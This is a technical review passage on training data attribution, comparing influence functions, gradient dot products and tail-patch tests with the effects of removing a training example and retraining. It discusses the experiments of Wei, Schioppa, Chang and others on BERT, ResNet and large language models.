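For a fact that the model learned early, removing a document from the whole training run can have a far larger effect than leaving it out of further training from the finished model. Suppose only one document states the fact, and a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, sets the probability of the right answer to $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The query asks for the same fact, so its loss is $-\log p$. Early training on the document raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.999, and nothing later changes $\theta$. Without the document, the final query loss would be 0.693 instead of 0.001, so the removal effect is 0.692. But in the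 finished model, the document's gradient is only $-(1-p)=-0.001$. With a learning rate of 0.1, leaving the document out of one further step would change the query loss by only 0.0000001.

The opposite can also happen. If later data overwrote what a document taught, removing the document from the original run would change little, but training the finished model on it again could lower the query loss a lot.

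The result also depends on how long the further training lasts. With weight decay, a long run without the document would slowly pull $\theta$ back towards 0, which would reveal the document's importance. For a model with a single optimum, further training and retraining end at the same parameters if both converge. For neural networks, Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to do. Too little may have no measurable effect, and too much produces a different model from the one under study.

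### Gradient scores as approximations to further training

Wei and colleagues define an example's sensitivity score as

$$R_{\text{further}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[L\big(q,\theta_T+\Delta(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{z\},\xi)\big)-L\big(q,\theta_T+\Delta(\mathcal{D},\xi)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta_T$ are the finished model's parameters, $\Delta$ is the change that further training makes to them, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. The second loss is needed because most networks stop training before they converge. Their query loss then keeps changing even when no example is missing, and the subtraction takes out that change.

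They derive the familiar gradient scores from this definition. Let $G$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the summed training loss at $\theta_T$, and let $g_z$ and $g_q$ be the gradients of the example and the query.

1. Assume that further training is short, so $\Delta$ is small. It then roughly minimises $G\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, where the last term penalises moving far from the finished model.
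2. Leave out the Hessian. The minimum is at $-G/\lambda$ with all the data and at $-(G-g_z)/\lambda$ without $z$. The difference is $g_z/\lambda$, and its dot product with the query gradient gives the score $\frac1\lambda\,g_q\cdot g_z$.
3. Keep the Hessian. For a small reduction in the weight of $z$, the difference per unit of weight becomes $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(g_z+H_z\Delta(\mathcal{D})\big)$, where $H_z$ is the Hessian of the example's own loss. Dropping the term with $H_z$, which is small near convergence, leaves the damped influence function $g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$.

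This derivation requires only that $\lambda$ be larger than the steepest downward curvature. Unlike the classical derivation, it doesn't assume that training has converged or that the loss has a single optimum. The dot product in the second step is the TracIn score computed from the final checkpoint alone.

As with SOURCE, a shorter run corresponds to a larger $\lambda$ in the formula. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvatures, the influence function weights all directions almost equally, so it is nearly a plain dot product. The formula therefore suggests that the dot product should work well for the first few steps and the influence function for longer training.

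### Removal in every batch

To remove $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples, Wei and colleagues subtract $L(z,\theta)/n$ from the loss of every batch. With batches of size $B$, an epoch normally uses $z$ once, with weight $1/B$. It has about $n/B$ batches, so the subtractions add up to the same weight. With 1,000 examples and batches of 100, ten subtractions of 0.001 cancel one contribution of 0.01. The result does not depend on which batch contains $z$, so it is closer to an average over positions, like the effect that SOURCE estimates, than to the effect of removing a single occurrence.

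Subtracting the loss after further training on the full data worked poorly on some datasets. It left a shift that was the same for all the examples but varied from epoch to epoch. In their main results, Wei and colleagues instead subtract the average loss over all the runs that each left out one example. The scores then show whether an example helped more than the average tested example, but not whether it helped at all.

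They trained small networks on four tabular datasets (concrete strength, energy use of buildings, credit risk and income), an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT on the film reviews in SST-2. They removed 100 examples one at a time from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the others, and repeated every further run with 100 data orders. For BERT alone, this took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. They compared the predicted and measured scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the scores are proportional.

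On the tabular data, the dot product agreed well with the results of further training at first, then less well as training continued. Agreement for influence functions computed with an iterative inverse-Hessian solver held steady or improved, but never reached the dot product's early peak. The derivation predicts roughly this pattern. The influence functions' low agreement may partly reflect the choice of $\lambda$, since Wei and colleagues saw agreement rise with heavier damping and didn't fully tune $\lambda$.

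Agreement was much lower on images and text, and Wei and colleagues concede that the scores may not resemble further training there at all. On the film reviews, almost every removal had an effect close to zero. The same two reviews were the most influential for nearly every query, so the cosine similarity depended mostly on how a method scored those two. Still, the measured effects contained some signal. When Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a fifth of the tested reviews, the effects after one epoch distinguished a flipped review from a correct one 99.5% of the time. On the credit and income data, the figures were 76% and 63%.

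Averaging over data orders improved agreement in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. On the concrete and energy data, Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores and the effect of removing an example and retraining from scratch. Noise may explain some of this, because the effect of removing a single example is hard to measure across separate training runs. Still, a score that predicts the next few epochs well does not show how much an example contributed to earlier training.

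### How quickly predictions fade

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, had already followed this decline step by step. They continued training BERT on film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from saved checkpoints. Each altered run used the same batches as the control, but subtracted a hundredth of one training example's loss from the loss on every batch. They tested 32 training examples this way, measured the effect on 16 queries after each step, and repeated the experiment nine times.

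For BERT, scores computed at the starting checkpoint correlated strongly with the measured effects after a few steps, but the correlation quickly dropped and stayed around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 but took longer to fade. BERT's correlation also faded more slowly when the model was trained with SGD instead of Adam. Using three checkpoints for TracIn didn't help, and rescaling the gradients to account for Adam made the predictions worse. Deng and colleagues later got better predictions by matching the optimizer, using a formula that followed Adam's averages through every later step, which a rescaled dot product can't do.

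Schioppa and colleagues explain the fading by the growing distance between the two runs. If $\varepsilon$ is the change in an example's weight, each step adds a new difference of at most $\eta_kC\varepsilon$ and enlarges the existing one by a factor of at most $1+\eta_kA$. Here $C$ limits the size of the example's gradient and $A$ limits the curvature. The distance after $T$ steps is therefore at most

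$$C\varepsilon S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{k<T}\eta_k .$$

In their experiments, the distance did grow exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly. They conclude that influence scores can predict only a limited number of further steps, and that testing them by retraining from scratch is a mistake.

The fading shows only that scores from one checkpoint go out of date, which may not be true of every gradient-based prediction. Exponential growth alone doesn't make a derivative wrong. If every step multiplied a shift by 1.01, the derivative would predict the final shift exactly. The scores in this test were computed at the starting checkpoint and didn't reflect the later steps. MAGIC, which differentiates through every step, predicted the effects of removals almost perfectly over several 100-step windows.

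The change to the data was also 500 times as large as removing an image. Wei and colleagues calculate that removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images means subtracting 1/50,000 of its loss from each batch, whereas the test used 1/100. A linear prediction should therefore stop working sooner for this change than for a real removal.

Schioppa and colleagues also used the scores to correct a wrong prediction, a task that needs only a short horizon. They found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, gave them the correct label and trained on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far better than relabelling random examples of the same class. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by 2% on average and cut the number of steps by 6%.

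### The tail-patch test

Wei and colleagues' experiment would take far too much computation for a large language model with thousands of queries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a much shorter form of further training, which they call a tail patch. It has four steps:

1. Give the finished model a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and choose the target answer, "USA".
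2. Use an attribution method to retrieve the ten highest-scoring passages for that answer.
3. Starting from the finished model each time, take one training step on a single passage with the original training settings.
4. Measure the change in the probability of the target answer, and average it over the ten passages and all the prompts.

Chang and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million web passages from the C4 collection, using 5,415 facts. Their own method, TrackStar, compares gradients computed at the finished model. It divides each gradient by the optimizer's running estimate of its usual size, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, corrects for directions that many examples share, and scales it to unit length. A passage's score for a fact is the dot product of their two processed gradients. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that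 matches words, and Gecko, which compares passages by meaning. The table shows the average rise in the target's probability, in percentage points.

| Passages chosen by | From 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | From C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation as stating the fact | 0.52 | – |
| BM25 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.71 | 1.95 |
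| TrackStar | 0.90 | 2.11 |

The dot product in the first column lacks the optimizer correction that the other gradient scores include. TrackStar's passages raised the probability more than sentences that state the fact did. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten from C4 for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text supporting a fact is often not the text that most influences the model's answer.

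The cosine's advantage is surprising, since a longer gradient should move the model further. Chang and colleagues attribute it to less noise in the ranking. Their optimizer, Adafactor, may also contribute, because it normally limits the size of each update and so reduces the advantage of a long gradient.

A tail patch doesn't show whether a passage's effect is specific to the fact being tested. One of TrackStar's top passages for the answer "English" was a web notice that repeatedly used the word. A training step on that notice could make "English" more likely after many unrelated prompts, but the test doesn't include any, so it can't detect this.

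### Why adding is not the mirror of removing

For the next update alone, slightly raising an example's weight and slightly lowering it have opposite effects of nearly equal size. But researchers usually want to know the effect of removing an example from earlier training, when the model was different. For the fact learned early, training on the document once more lowers the query loss by 0.0000001, while removing it from the original run raises the loss by 0.692.

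Chang and colleagues' results show the same saturation. TrackStar's Wikipedia passages raised the target's probability by 1.42 points for facts that the model got wrong and by 0.69 points for facts it already knew. For sentences annotated as stating the fact, the figures were 1.10 and 0.32. A passage may therefore score poorly because the model has already learned the fact from it. TrackStar also retrieved fewer passages that state the fact when the fact was among the most common. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients are now small.

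Adding a passage can also have an effect where removing it has none. The Wikipedia sentences were separate from the model's training data, so unless a sentence also appeared in C4, the model had never trained on it and there was nothing to remove. Even for a C4 passage, the added training step differs from the original one, because the passage makes up the whole batch instead of sharing it with 1,023 others.

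### Later versions

More recent tests often train on all the top examples together, which takes one step per query instead of ten. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* describes this version, and *LoRIF* applies it to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. On the smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, a step on the top eight examples scored 0.99% with the paper's own method, 0.55% with LoGRA and 0.41% with a gradient dot product. The experimenters tuned the learning rate by hand because they couldn't reproduce the enormous batches of the original training, so scores are comparable only within a model.

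Tail patches may be a reasonable substitute for retraining when comparing similar methods. On GPT-2, the methods with a higher LDS in *LoRIF* also tended to have a higher tail-patch score. But many of the points in that comparison were related gradient methods with different amounts of compression, and compression could easily lower both scores. The method furthest from the trend was the only one that didn't use gradients. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that tail patches can compare different kinds of method, and no evidence that they can predict the size of a removal effect.

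Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the usual calculation by briefly training a finished model towards a generated sentence and, separately, away from it. They then ranked the training texts by how much their losses differed between the two resulting models. This works to first order because the dot product of two gradients is symmetric, so a step on the generated sentence changes a training text's loss as much as a step on that text would change the sentence's loss.

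Their tail-patch score is the absolute change in the sentence's likelihood, so a text that makes the sentence less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. For a small model trained on books, a step on 20 random texts changed the likelihood by 43%, compared with 61% for texts TrackStar chose and 471% for texts their own method chose. Even a step on random texts can therefore change a small model substantially. *STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the change after a step on random examples to account for this. It reports negative differences for pretrained models as a success, although a negative value would ordinarily mean that the chosen examples helped less than random ones.

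Berdoz and colleagues also compared their tail patches with actual removal. For four generated sentences, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained from scratch. Removing the texts chosen by their method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. Four sentences are too few to establish how often a tail patch and a removal agree. The model was also trained on only 2 million tokens, so it may still have had much to learn from its data. If so, saturation, the main reason for the two tests to disagree, was unlikely to occur.
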